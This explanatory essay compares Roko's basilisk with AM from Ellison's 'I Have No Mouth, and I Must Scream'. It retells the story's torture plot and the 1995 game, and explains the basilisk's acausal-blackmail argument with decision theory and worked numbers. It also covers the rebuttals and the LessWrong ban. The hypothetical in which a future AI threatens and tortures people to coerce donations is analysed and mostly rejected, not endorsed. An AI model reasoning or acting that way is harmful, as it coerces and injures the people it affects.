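# Roko's basilisk and AM from "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream": how the two are confused

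## AM in Harlan Ellison's story, and the forum post it is compared with

Roko's basilisk and AM are imaginary artificial intelligences that torture people. The basilisk comes from a 2010 argument on an internet forum, and AM comes from a 1967 short story. People who encounter them online often confuse them, or explain the basilisk by pointing to AM. The mistake is easy to make because "an all-powerful computer torments people without end" roughly describes both.

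On 23 July 2010 a user named Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Roko imagined a future AI with enormous power and good intentions. He suggested that it might have committed in advance to punishing anyone who had known about the dangers to humanity's survival and had not given all their spare money to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would make people give more today, making a good future more likely. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, the name comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put the hearer at risk. Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build an AI of this kind, and other LessWrong users mostly rejected it. "Roko's basilisk" now names both the argument and the AI in it.

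AM is more than forty years older than Roko's basilisk. Harlan Ellison's thirteen-page story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" first appeared in the March 1967 issue of the American science fiction magazine IF and won a Hugo Award the following year. The narrator, Ted, is one of AM's five captives, the last people alive. Nearly everything the reader learns about AM comes from him or from what the captives tell each other.

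### Three war computers become one

The history of AM takes up less than a page. Gorrister, another of the five, tells it at a campfire to comfort Benny, whom AM has just blinded. He has told it a thousand times before. The Cold War turned into a third world war, which became too complex for people to run, so they sank shafts into the earth and built computers to run it for them: a Chinese AM, a Russian AM and a "Yankee" AM. The builders kept adding parts until the machines had honeycombed the planet. One day AM woke up, knew what it was and linked itself together. It began feeding in "all the killing data", and went on until everyone was dead except the five people it brought down into its caverns.

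Gorrister does not say which weapons AM used, how long the killing took or whether anyone fought back. Ted says that only a blasted skin remains on the surface.

AM's name first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, and later for Adaptive Manipulator. When the machine became conscious and linked itself up, people called it an Aggressive Menace, but by then the warning was too late to be of use. Finally it called itself AM, after the "am" in Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The first two names describe the machine's job, but the last refers only to its existence, and Ted thinks AM's problem is roughly that it can only exist.

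### A hundred and nine years in the caverns

When the story opens, the five have been inside AM for 109 years. AM keeps them from aging, feeds them filth or nothing, and stops them when they try to kill themselves. It has also changed most of them. Benny, once a handsome and brilliant professor, is now half ape and mad. Gorrister was a conscientious objector and peace marcher, and AM has made him indifferent to everything. Nimdok has to use a name that AM chose because it liked the sound. He goes off alone into the dark and comes back white and shaking, and the others never learn why. Ted claims that AM has made Ellen, the only woman, promiscuous, but he is so spiteful about her that his account is hard to trust. He says that AM has left his own mind alone.

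The five characters travel in search of food. Nimdok has a vision of canned goods in ice caverns a hundred miles away, and the others go with him although they suspect another trick. On the way, Benny tries to climb towards the surface, and AM destroys his eyes with a light that pours out of them. A monstrous bird that AM has made and placed beneath the North Pole causes a hurricane, which hurls all five through miles of corridor. Later, an earthquake swallows Ellen and Nimdok. Angels bring back their mangled bodies that night to the sound of "Go Down Moses", and soon the two are walking behind the others again, though AM has left Ellen with a limp.

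The cans are real, but AM has supplied nothing to open them with. Benny, crazy with hunger, attacks Gorrister and starts to eat his face. Gorrister's screams bring spears of ice down from the roof, and Ted realizes that AM, which has prevented every suicide, may be too slow to prevent a killing. He drives one spear into Benny and another into Gorrister. Ellen understands and kills Nimdok with an icicle, and then Ted kills Ellen. AM cannot revive any of the four, although it can keep people alive through almost anything.

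Ellison thought of these killings as kindness. In *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (Toperzer, 2013), he calls them "an act of great mercy", and The Bedlam Files' *I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream*, an essay on the story and its adaptations, quotes a similar phrase of his, "a final act of love and self-denial". Ted is the one who denies himself, since nobody is left to kill him.

AM prevents Ted, the narrator, from killing himself by turning him into a soft, slow, jelly-like creature with no mouth, fog-filled holes for eyes and rubbery stumps for arms. It also stretches and shrinks his sense of time, so that a single word takes him ten months. He guesses that some hundreds of years have passed. AM leaves his mind intact so he can remember the four people he killed and keep doubting whether he did right. He takes a little comfort in knowing that they are safe and that AM is angrier than ever.

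### What AM wants

AM explains itself once, after the hurricane, when it enters Ted's unconscious mind and speaks from a pillar of steel with neon lettering. It says that it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that if the word "hate" were written on every nanoangstrom of them (a length far smaller than an atom), all those words would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans at that instant. People quote this passage, which describes how much AM hates but not why. AM says the hatred has been growing since it began to live, but it complains of nothing in particular that Ted or the others did.

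Ted wakes believing that AM has made him understand why it punishes the survivors. In his account, people gave the machine consciousness by accident and left it trapped, allowed "to think, but to do nothing with it". It could not wander, wonder or belong anywhere. In its rage it killed almost everybody but was still trapped, so it kept five people to punish forever. Ted says the punishment could never lessen AM's hatred and would only keep AM "reminded, amused, proficient at hating man".

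AM can make suns and hurricanes, but only inside its own body, and most of its wonders are borrowed. Ted traces the great bird to Norse mythology, and the manna, the burning bush and the angels come from the Bible. AM seems able to copy and enlarge things but not to invent them. Pain is the exception. Ted says that when AM touches his mind, it uses every sensation he has ever had and then devises new ones.

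Ted, the narrator, sounds paranoid. Shortly before he boasts that his mind is untouched, he decides that the other four are in league against him. Ellison told Toperzer that Ted is psychotic and that anything he says may be true or may be a delusion. But Ellison agreed with Ted about AM's motive. He described a conscious machine with great powers that "can't go anywhere, it can't do anything, it's trapped", and compared it to an unloved child whose family ignores it. Humanity, he said, had given AM sentience "but no future, no movement, no destiny". He also said, though Ted does not, that AM's makers had programmed it for war and put all their own flaws into it. This fits his statement, quoted by The Bedlam Files, that the story attacks only the human misuse of technology and not technology itself.

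Ted also offers a second, weaker explanation, that all machines have always had an innate loathing for the soft creatures who built them. The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde picks out this line in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* and calls AM's motive the stickiest point in the story. She argues that consciousness need not bring emotion with it, so a machine that could think but had no feelings programmed into it might not want to wipe anyone out, or to do anything at all. This seems a fair doubt about real machines. Within the story, it counts more against the "innate loathing" than against the rage at being trapped, because AM plainly has feelings, and a creature with feelings could come to hate whoever shut it in.

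On either explanation, the torture has no further goal. AM has already killed everyone else and rules what is left of the planet, and torturing five people cannot get it anything it still lacks. Ellison told Toperzer that AM keeps them "for no greater purpose than to torment them".

AM also asks nothing of its captives. It never tells them to worship it, serve it, apologise or change, and it never says that the pain will stop if they do. It blinds Benny when he tries to escape, so it does forbid at least one thing, but the captives who stay put go on suffering too. AM also appears as a burning bush and tells the five that they may kill the hurricane bird if they want to eat. This is not a real offer, because it gives them only two crude bows with arrows and a water pistol to use against a creature with a head the size of a mansion. Similarly, it lets them reach a store of canned food but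 gives them no way to open the cans. Ted's final punishment is closer to an exception, because AM makes him suffer for helping to kill the other captives, which Ted calls revenge. But AM had not announced this penalty beforehand, and it can't deter Ted from killing again because he is the only captive left.

The story also gives no reason why AM chose these five. Ted says none of them knows. Gorrister had marched for peace, so AM can hardly have chosen the people most to blame for a war computer, and in the text published in IF, none of the others has any stated connection with building it. AM makes the five suffer because they are human and it holds them captive. Its speech in the steel pillar is addressed to "you" and is about humans in general.

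### What the 1995 game changes

For twenty-eight years, Ellison did not explain AM's choice of survivors. "I never said why AM selected these five", he told Toperzer, and the computer game he designed with David Sears and David Mullich grew out of that question. Sears asked him why AM had saved these people, and the two worked out a past for each character. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* calls the reason for AM's choice the central question of the game, which came out in November 1995 and was released on current consoles in March 2025.

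In the game, AM sends each of the five into a private world built around that person's past. Gorrister feels guilty about having his wife committed to a mental institution. Benny, a professor in the story, is now an army officer who killed his own men for falling short of his standards. Ted lived by swindling rich women. Nimdok was a Nazi doctor who experimented on prisoners. To get them through, the player must have them face what they did and act better this time. In a scene Ellison described to Toperzer, Gorrister finds his former wife hanging in a meat locker and has to forgive her, which he does by taking her off the hook. A "spiritual barometer" on the screen rises with good acts and falls with bad ones, and a high reading improves the player's chance of destroying AM at the end.

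All this makes AM more like a judge of past conduct. Nothing in the story suggests that AM examined five people's lives and chose a punishment to suit each one, but a player could come away thinking so.

The likeness is only partial. Ellen's world is built around a rape she suffered, so AM exploits people's trauma as much as their guilt. The player beats AM through good conduct, as defined by the game's designers rather than by AM. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction complains that the game offers no real moral choices, because progress depends on doing whatever the designers thought virtuous. AM does make offers in this version, but it cheats on them. It promises Gorrister the death he longs for and then sabotages every means of dying, and it promises Ted his freedom for solving a puzzle that turns out to be a feint. Nimdok's research gave AM the techniques it uses to prolong the captives'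 lives and reshape their bodies. He is the only one of the five whose work is known to have helped the machine, but AM tortures him along with the rest.

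## How Roko's argument works and why it was rejected

AM tortures people because it hates them, whereas the AI in Roko's argument is well-meaning. Roko's explanation for why such an AI might still hurt people rests on several ideas that were common on LessWrong in 2010 but rare elsewhere.

His post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted it, but RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki often critical of LessWrong, preserves the central paragraph and summarises the rest. Roko had described the "burden" a day earlier. Some readers believed the Singularity Institute, the research organisation behind LessWrong, was doing the most important work. They could not give it everything they had without neglecting the people they loved, and some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money.

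### What a well-meaning AI might want from the past

The institute hoped to build a "Friendly" AI, one that preserves what humans value. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that such an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

Roko reasoned that an AI with this goal would want to prevent deaths. About 150,000 people die every day, so each day without the AI means deaths it could have prevented. Donations made early enough might bring it about sooner, or make humanity more likely to survive to build it. The AI would therefore have a reason to influence what people did before it existed, and the threat of punishment was meant to do this. Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish" donors who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) and held money back.

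Roko recognized that this would be unfair. People who had ignored the problem would enjoy the good future, while perhaps the less generous half of the donors would find it a living hell. He called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", because an AI that cared only about total human welfare might accept it.

### A threat from something that does not exist yet

By the time the AI exists, people have already either donated or not, and punishing them can't change that. Roko relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) to get around this difficulty. TDT is easiest to explain through a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

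A being called Omega, which predicts people almost perfectly, offers you two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. Omega has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, you should take both, since your choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. People who reason this way get $1,000. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), you should choose as if you were deciding the result of the reasoning that your choice and Omega's prediction share, so you take only the opaque box and get the million.

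You could also get the million by precommitment, which means binding yourself in advance to an act you would have no reason to do when the time comes. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, points out that the "pre-" is misleading under TDT, because an agent that follows the theory can commit after Omega has filled the boxes and still behave as though it had committed before.

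In Roko's argument, the donor predicts how a future AI will reason, as Omega predicts the chooser in Newcomb's problem. When the AI decides much later whether to punish, it treats its decision as also determining what the donor predicted. If the donor predicts well, an AI that punishes will have received more donations. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the threatener, with no message or causal contact between them.

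Roko's argument relied on timeless decision theory (TDT), which was unfinished. Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on TDT postpones the formal statement of the theory, so nobody could calculate what an AI running it would do. Academic philosophers have not taken up this line of work much. A philosopher who refereed a later paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on a related theory recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper. The referee published the report in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has had trouble gaining acceptance and why it seems wrong.

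If the donor had been dead for centuries when the AI arrived, the AI would build a simulation of the donor's mind and punish the simulation. Yudkowsky held that a mind is a pattern of information and that an exact copy of you is you, so a donor who agreed with him would fear the copy's pain as their own. Retellings have made the punishment more lurid. In Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, as quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), the AI tortures a perfect copy "for billions of subjective years". Roko's central paragraph does not specify a duration. Some versions add that you might already be the copy. Stuart Armstrong had posted that idea on LessWrong that February, but Roko did not use it.

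A threat cannot influence people who don't know about it, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing them. Roko's original condition for punishment was that the donor knew about existential risks, whether or not they knew his argument. But he added that a donor who gave more because they feared punishment would make the AI even more likely to punish, presumably because threats worked on that person. Some commenters complained that Roko had put them at risk by posting the argument.

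### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor loses 10 by giving and sees a 0.001 chance that refusing will bring a punishment that loses her 100,000. Her expected loss from refusing is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, ten times her loss from giving, so she gives. She would still give at any probability above 0.0001, where the two losses are equal.

Suppose the AI loses 1 unit of value by punishing one person and gains 50 from a donation. The table shows what the AI gets from three kinds of donor.

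| Donor | AI that punishes refusers | AI that never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only if threatened | 50 | 0 |
| Ignores threats and refuses | −1 | 0 |
| Would give anyway | 50 | 50 |

The threat is useful only against someone who donates because of it. It adds nothing if the person would have donated anyway, and carrying it out against someone who ignores threats uses resources without any benefit.

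An AI that could not tell these people apart would have to guess. If the threat has a probability *p* of turning a refuser into a giver, it is worth 50*p* − (1 − *p*) to the AI, which is positive when *p* is more than 1/51, or about 2%. But the loss of 1 from a failed threat covers only the AI's own effort. A benevolent AI would also have to count the victim's pain. If it gave her loss of 100,000 full weight on the same scale, the threat would have to work more than 99.9% of the time to be worth making.

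### Why most readers rejected it

Many LessWrong commenters objected that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. Once it exists, punishing someone who refused to donate lowers its utility by 1 and brings it no benefit. A potential donor who expects the AI to see this will put the chance of punishment below 0.0001 and keep her money.

Yudkowsky gave the same objection in a 2014 Reddit comment, which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) reproduces in full. But he admitted that the objection assumes causal decision theory, while Roko had assumed TDT. The two theories differ in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal, but Yudkowsky designed TDT partly so that two agents who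 understood each other could cooperate. He conceded that if an agent can keep to a bargain in that game when betrayal would benefit it, it might also carry out a threat when doing so no longer benefits it.

Ignoring blackmail as a matter of policy is a better reply because it also holds under TDT. The donor then belongs in the second row of the table, where threatening her is a waste. The AI's accuracy now protects her, since the better it models her, the more reliably it can predict that the threat will fail. RationalWiki adds that an AI that models her too poorly to predict this could not make a copy close enough to count as her, so it would have nobody to punish. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky had recommended ignoring all acausal blackmail while accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides. He thought this policy was obviously right but acknowledged that nobody had yet proved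 it.

The argument also needs the two sides to know a great deal about each other. Omega is a nearly perfect predictor, whereas a person in 2010 had only a vague idea of some future AI. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried. The AI would also prefer to bluff, since in the example it would get the same 50 from frightened donors without spending the 1 to punish the others. To rule out a bluff, the donor would have to know the AI's reasoning in fine detail. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, says he would want "at least a planet-sized brain" before trying to simulate an AI that might blackmail him.

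The argument has other weak points. To copy someone long dead, the AI would need information about them that no longer exists. Many people do not care about a copy of themselves as they care about themselves, so the threat would not sway them. The novelist Charles Stross argued that if the AI grows by repeatedly improving a simpler "seed" program, the people alive today will have had only a very indirect part in creating it. Punishing them for its late arrival would be like blaming Hitler's great-great-grandmother for Hitler. The argument requires all its assumptions to be true, so each doubtful one makes its conclusion less likely.

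Yudkowsky also denied that a Friendly AI would torture people at all. He put the probability at roughly zero and said that if he ever expected a design to do so, he would build a different AI.

These replies may not refute every version of the argument. One commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI would not punish people anyway, if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. With the numbers above, an increase of 2% would be enough. But the AI could also bluff by threatening punishment and not carrying it out. If donors cannot tell a bluff from a real threat, punishing those who refuse wins no extra donations. This answers the commenter's question for people as they are now.

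It is less clear that this defence would work for better-informed minds. Another commenter agreed that blackmail between AIs and humans probably fails today, but feared that the defence might no longer apply once advanced AI existed. Yudkowsky said he was holding back some further obstacles in case somebody found a way round the ones he had described. In April 2026 a LessWrong user argued that the basilisk may work on humans after all, and readers voted the post down to a score of minus eight. How agents should deal with threats from others who can predict them is still an open problem in decision theory, but that gives today's donors little reason to fear Roko's AI.

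### What Roko wanted

Many retellings present the argument as an appeal for money, in which people must give to AI research or the AI will torture them. In a 2015 LessWrong post correcting such accounts, Rob Bensinger pointed out that this nearly reverses Roko's conclusion, which was that nobody should build an AI on CEV. The retellings keep Roko's premise, that such an AI might torture people who gave too little, but replace his conclusion with a call to help build it quickly.

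The comments on the original post support Bensinger's account. When another user objected that such threats were more likely to send a mob to storm the institute than to raise money for it, Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk. Bensinger also noted that the sites accusing people of using the basilisk to raise money never gave an example of anyone doing so.

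The post did contain some advice for donors, the "Quantum Billionaire Trick" of its title, which may have added to the confusion. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. Roko suggested buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate any winnings. Some version of the buyer would win and donate, and the AI would have to count the bargain as kept. When asked whether he was doing this himself, Roko answered "sure". He seems to have taken the threat seriously enough to look for a cheap way out, while arguing that nobody should build an AI that would make such a threat.

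### The ban and its effects

Yudkowsky replied on 24 July, the day after the post, according to Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's*, an article on such thought experiments as a kind of religion. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capitals, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. Then he deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic. In his deletion notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko himself had reported that someone at the institute was having nightmares about the idea.

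Outsiders took this as a sign that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right about CEV, but had been shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed could get people tortured. He also feared that a repaired version of the argument might work, and treated all such arguments as a possible information hazard, meaning true information that can harm people who learn it or let others do harm. Since nobody stood to gain from reading about the idea, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He has since called removing it "a huge mistake".

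The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the basilisk famous. It also removed the rebuttals, which made up most of the deleted discussion. Frightened readers who could not find them on LessWrong wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors wrote their article partly in response. Roko left the site and deleted his other posts. He later wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and put the probability of harm to himself at about 1 in 500.

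In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's scattered readership, 142 people said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, 189 said they had but only because they worry about everything, and 1,275 said they never had. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures can't show how common the fear was among all readers. Even a moment's unease counted as anxiety. Asked about the longest time they had spent worrying, only 93 of about 1,500 people said a day or more. On a separate question, 75 people, or 5%, said that Roko's argument was correct.

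The fear is serious for a few people. Raemon wrote in 2023 that about once a month a new user arrived on LessWrong worried about the basilisk or something like it. Explanations rarely satisfied them, because they always thought of another case that nobody had ruled out. He suspected that many were stuck in a loop of anxiety that more argument would make worse, and suggested exercise, sleep, time with friends and, if the worry lasted, a therapist.

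## Where the comparison appears and why it is drawn

Published pieces that mention both Roko's basilisk and AM are hard to find, and ones that say outright that they are the same machine are even harder to find. People may well say so in video comments, on Reddit or on fan wikis, but there are too few published examples to show that the confusion is widespread. Those examples either note a similarity or use AM to explain what the basilisk is not.

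### The cases on record

The post of 8 July 2026 on West Coast Stat Views that quotes Chivers's book comes closest to equating the two. The blogger regards the fear of the basilisk as belief in magic, finds "definite echoes" of Ellison's story in it, and describes AM as "a non-omniscient computer that has to settle for torturing the last surviving humans". The words "settle for" imply that AM is a weaker basilisk. Both machines supposedly want the same thing, but AM can only hurt people who are still alive, while the basilisk can rebuild the dead and hurt them too.

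The blogger then turns to what they consider a much older precedent, an all-powerful being that revives you and punishes you for eternity "for making it angry". Unlike AM, Roko's AI isn't angry with anyone, so the post gives the basilisk AM's anger without calling it AM.

The same post had already quoted the correct motive, in a passage from Chivers where the AI offers not to torture people who work to bring it about as fast as possible. But the blogger sets aside the question of why an AI would go to such trouble when it can't influence the past, and proposes to "focus on the threat itself". Without its purpose, the threat is just a powerful machine hurting somebody, and anger is the easiest explanation for that.

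Wikipedia's article on Roko's basilisk makes a looser connection by listing Ellison's story under "See also", between The Game (a joke contest that you lose by thinking about it) and the singleton (a hypothetical single power that runs the world). The list describes the story only as a 1967 short story by Harlan Ellison, so readers have to work out the connection themselves. Wikipedia's article on the story does not link back to the basilisk, but it refers readers to *The Amazing Digital Circus*, a web series loosely inspired by Ellison.

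RationalWiki's editors seem to use AM mainly as a contrast to Roko's AI. In the 2021 version of their article, they explain that Roko's AI is not "a malicious or evil superintelligence" and give seven fictional examples of one, listing AM first, ahead of HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet from the *Terminator* films. They write that Roko's AI is the one people get if everything goes right. They mention AM once more, in a reply to the idea that one should obey the basilisk just in case. But they leave Ellison's story out of their long list of novels, games and television episodes that borrow from the basilisk or resemble it.

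### What the two machines have in common

AM is a more tempting comparison than most of the other machines on that list because it is famous for keeping people alive in order to hurt them, while HAL and Skynet are famous for killing them. In 2015 the musician Grimes put a character named after the basilisk in a music video. RationalWiki quotes her as saying that the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence", a description that also fits Ted.

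Both machines make death a less reliable escape from suffering. AM prevents suicide, and four of its captives get free only by being killed in the ice caverns. Roko's AI could punish a copy of a donor who had died long before. This may be part of why both ideas are so unpleasant to think about, since death normally limits how much anyone can suffer.

The basilisk's motive is also much harder to retell than its punishment. According to RationalWiki, the AI appears to a newcomer to act "only for purposes of revenge", because it punishes people long after they acted or failed to act, when it is too late to deter or reform them. The short version leaves out the decision theory behind the punishment, which takes several paragraphs and a thought experiment about boxes, Newcomb's problem, to explain. Someone who hears only that version and wonders what sort of computer would do this may reasonably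 think of AM.

Even careful short versions of Roko's basilisk leave out a good deal. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry begins with "a sufficiently powerful AI agent" that would have an incentive to torture anyone who imagined it but did not help create it. Those opening lines don't mention that the AI means well, so only the word "incentive" separates it from AM, and a retelling that drops the word loses the distinction. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* introduces an AI that becomes "self-aware and ultimately all-powerful", which also sounds like AM when it woke up. Roko's argument needs a machine that can predict people and punish them, but the machine doesn't have to be self-aware.

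LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk probably made garbled versions of it more common. Bensinger's 2015 post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, describes "a stew of rumors and partly-understood forum logs" from which outsiders tried to reconstruct events. He was explaining why people overestimated how many LessWrong users believed the argument, but the same conditions would also help a simple story about a vengeful computer spread more easily than a complicated one about prediction.

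### Anger without Ellison

People also imagine the basilisk as angry when nobody has mentioned AM. A thread on the Penny Arcade forums, *Roko's Basilisk, or why we're all going to robot hell*, opens with a fair summary of the argument. The poster likens the AI to Multivac, the computer that looks after humanity in Isaac Asimov's stories, and says it would torture people "for, you know, the good of humanity". Within a few replies, someone asks why anyone would attribute a human emotion like retribution to the AI. Another user answers that the AI has no desire for retribution and tortures people because an earlier start would do more good than the torture does harm.

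The same correction appears further down ("It has nothing to do with being angry or any other emotion"), yet later posters still write about "a cruel and vengeful AI god". The distinction might be hard to see from outside because, as one user suggests, a superintelligence that needed to frighten people could feign rage, much as a parent may yell at a child without being angry. Such an AI might behave like AM in public without feeling any rage.

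The 2018 role-playing game book *Night Horrors: Enemy Action*, which RationalWiki's editors quote, goes furthest in changing the AI's motive. The character who proposes its version, Rossum's Basilisk, asks what would happen if the AI "wasn't benevolent", and then, "What if it resented us for not creating it fast enough?" This replaces the incentive in Roko's scenario with a grudge. AM instead resents having been made at all, but a reader who met the basilisk in this form would have good reason to think the two machines alike.

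Some writers evidently expect readers to mistake the basilisk for a vengeful machine. Kook Science, a small wiki, specifies that the threat would come from a "utilitarian moral imperative", not from malevolence. RationalWiki's editors make the same point with their list of evil computers. Such denials suggest that the vengeful reading is natural, though they can't show how many people hold it. None of this evidence suggests that Ellison's story caused it.

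### Two kinds of hell

A more likely source is religion. Roko wrote of a "living hell" for the less generous donors, and many people who explain his argument use the same image. *La extraña teoría/dilema/experimento mental del Basilisco de Roko* (Alvy, 2018), a Spanish post prompted by an episode of the comedy *Silicon Valley*, illustrates the argument with one of Gustave Doré's pictures for *Paradise Lost*. The Last Word on Nothing, a science blog, calls the basilisk's terms "basically the deal offered by most religions", in which a benevolent superior intelligence exists and will torture you forever if you don't support it.

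The parallel with religion extends to one of Roko's odder conditions, that the AI spares people who knew nothing of the danger. RationalWiki notes that many Christian and Islamic theologians have held that people who never hear of the true religion will be saved, or will get a chance to accept it, while those who hear and reject it go to hell. It advises confused readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer", which makes much of the argument easier to follow.

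The most developed version of this reading is *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler. She examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, especially Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is the prudent bet when the stakes are heaven and hell. She also treats the expectation of a Singularity with a will of its own as an example of implicit religion, a term for commitments that take a religious form among people who may not think of themselves as religious.

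Critics read AM as a god long before Roko's post. Charles J. Brady's *The Computer as a Symbol of God*, published in 1976, is subtitled "Ellison's Macabre Exodus". The story resembles Exodus in its manna, its burning bush and its use of "Go Down Moses", a song about the Israelites' escape from Egypt, but the captives' march does not end in a promised land.

Jeremy Withers wrote in 2017 about the influence of Dante's *Inferno* on the story. The last part of the captives' journey looks a lot like the bottom of Dante's hell, a lake of ice where Satan stands, kept frozen by the wind from his wings. Nearby, Count Ugolino, who starved to death in a tower, gnaws the head of the archbishop who locked him up. The hurricane bird resembles this Satan, and Benny's attack on Gorrister in the ice caverns resembles Ugolino's meal.

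Unlike Dante's sinners, Ellison's captives mostly don't receive punishments that suit their sins. The 1995 game is closer to Dante in this respect than the story is.

Both machines remind people of God and hell, but they resemble different parts of religion. The basilisk mainly resembles an argument for obedience, in which anyone who knows the terms had better accept them. In AM's story, the resemblance lies in the miracles, the landscape and the overwhelming power of one side over the other. Someone who hears that both stories are "really about hell" could easily miss this difference, because a threat of hell and a description of hell use the same images.

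### Harry Potter and a picture that kills

Many introductions to Roko's basilisk start with something other than AM. IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* (2025) and Grunge's *Roko's Basilisk* both mention Harry Potter, whose second book features a basilisk. IFLScience then traces the idea's origins to the prisoner's dilemma, while Grunge compares the snake's gaze to looking at a terrible truth.

The first science fiction story compared with Roko's argument was David Langford's "BLIT", not Ellison's. According to RationalWiki, a LessWrong user called jimrandomh commented on Roko's original post that the idea resembled the story's "basilisk", an image that harms whoever looks at it. Another user was calling the argument "Roko's basilisk" by early 2011.

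These comparisons focus on the danger of knowing about the argument, which is what the name "basilisk" refers to. AM doesn't help explain that danger, because its captives suffer regardless of what they know, and reading the story in 1967 didn't make anyone a target. Writers who choose AM usually consider the punishment the interesting part of the argument.

### "USS Callister"

"USS Callister", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, resembles both machines, and some writers have linked it to Roko's basilisk and others to AM. In the episode, a programmer named Robert Daly feels that his colleagues don't respect him. He uses their DNA to make conscious digital copies of them, traps the copies in a private version of his company's online game, and torments them when they fail to play along.

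Liptak's essay *Trapped in the machine*, written after a sequel to the episode came out in 2025, compares the episode to Ellison's story. He sees Daly and AM as having the same absolute control over somebody else's reality and using it for pleasure. Several details also match. Daly turns crew members into monsters, as AM turns Benny into an ape, and he removes a woman's face when she rejects him. Liptak does not mention the basilisk.

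RationalWiki lists the Black Mirror episode "USS Callister" among scenarios similar to Roko's, even though it describes Daly's motive as "revenge for perceived slights". The similarity must lie in the copies. Daly punishes simulated minds for what the originals did, as the AI does in Roko's argument. But he keeps his game secret from his living colleagues, so hurting their copies can't make them treat him any better. The episode combines the basilisk's method with a motive much closer to AM's, and a viewer who knows it could easily take the basilisk and AM for variations on one idea.

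Daly does make one threat that serves a purpose. He throws a copy of a crew member's child out of an airlock and keeps the child's DNA so that he can do it again if the father disobeys. "White Christmas", another *Black Mirror* episode on RationalWiki's list, has more cruelty that serves a purpose. People torture digital copies until the copies agree to work as household assistants. This torture is meant to change the copy's own behaviour, whereas Roko's AI would punish a copy to influence the original.

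The closest match on the list is Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which a society runs simulated hells for the minds of its dead so that the living will behave.

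## What the comparison gets wrong and what it gets right

LessWrong's wiki reduces Roko's argument to two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob exists, but she has read the program he will run. Under that program, Bob does things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If she is certain that Bob will one day exist, she seems to have a reason to pay.

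If Bob is AM, the program does things Alice dislikes whether or not she pays. She therefore has no reason to pay, though she may be just as frightened.

### Five differences

Roko's AI gets nothing out of torture itself and would spend resources on it only to secure donations, so anyone who can make the punishment not worth those resources has a defence. Yudkowsky has described a defence of this kind for the ultimatum game, in which two players must agree how to split some money or both get nothing. Suppose the sum is $10, you think $5 each is fair, and the other player demands $6. Yudkowsky would agree slightly less than five times in six, so that the other player gets, on average, slightly less than the $5 a fair demand would have brought. He was writing about agents who race to commit themselves first, not about the basilisk, but the method should work on anyone who makes threats for gain.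 It fails against a player like AM, whose aim is to leave you with nothing, because refusing about one time in six gives that player what it wants.

Several objections to Roko's argument also don't apply to AM, because AM acts out of hatred. LessWrong commenters doubted that the AI would carry out its threat once it existed, but AM wants the torture for its own sake and doesn't need timeless decision theory to justify it. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could call an AI "friendly" if it used torture and blackmail, since both go against common human values, but nobody calls AM friendly. RationalWiki lists about a dozen assumptions behind the basilisk, many of them about copies and decision theory. AM needs only two of them in any form: that this particular machine has a real chance of existing, and that it has no better use for its resources than torture, which is AM's predicament in the story.

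The machines also choose their victims differently. Roko's AI punishes people who knew about the danger and held back. AM keeps five people for reasons Ellison never gives in the story. If a machine picked five survivors at random from today's eight billion people, each person's chance of being chosen would be one in 1.6 billion, so almost everyone would have to fear death rather than torture. A donor who believed Roko, however, had reason to think the AI would single her out.

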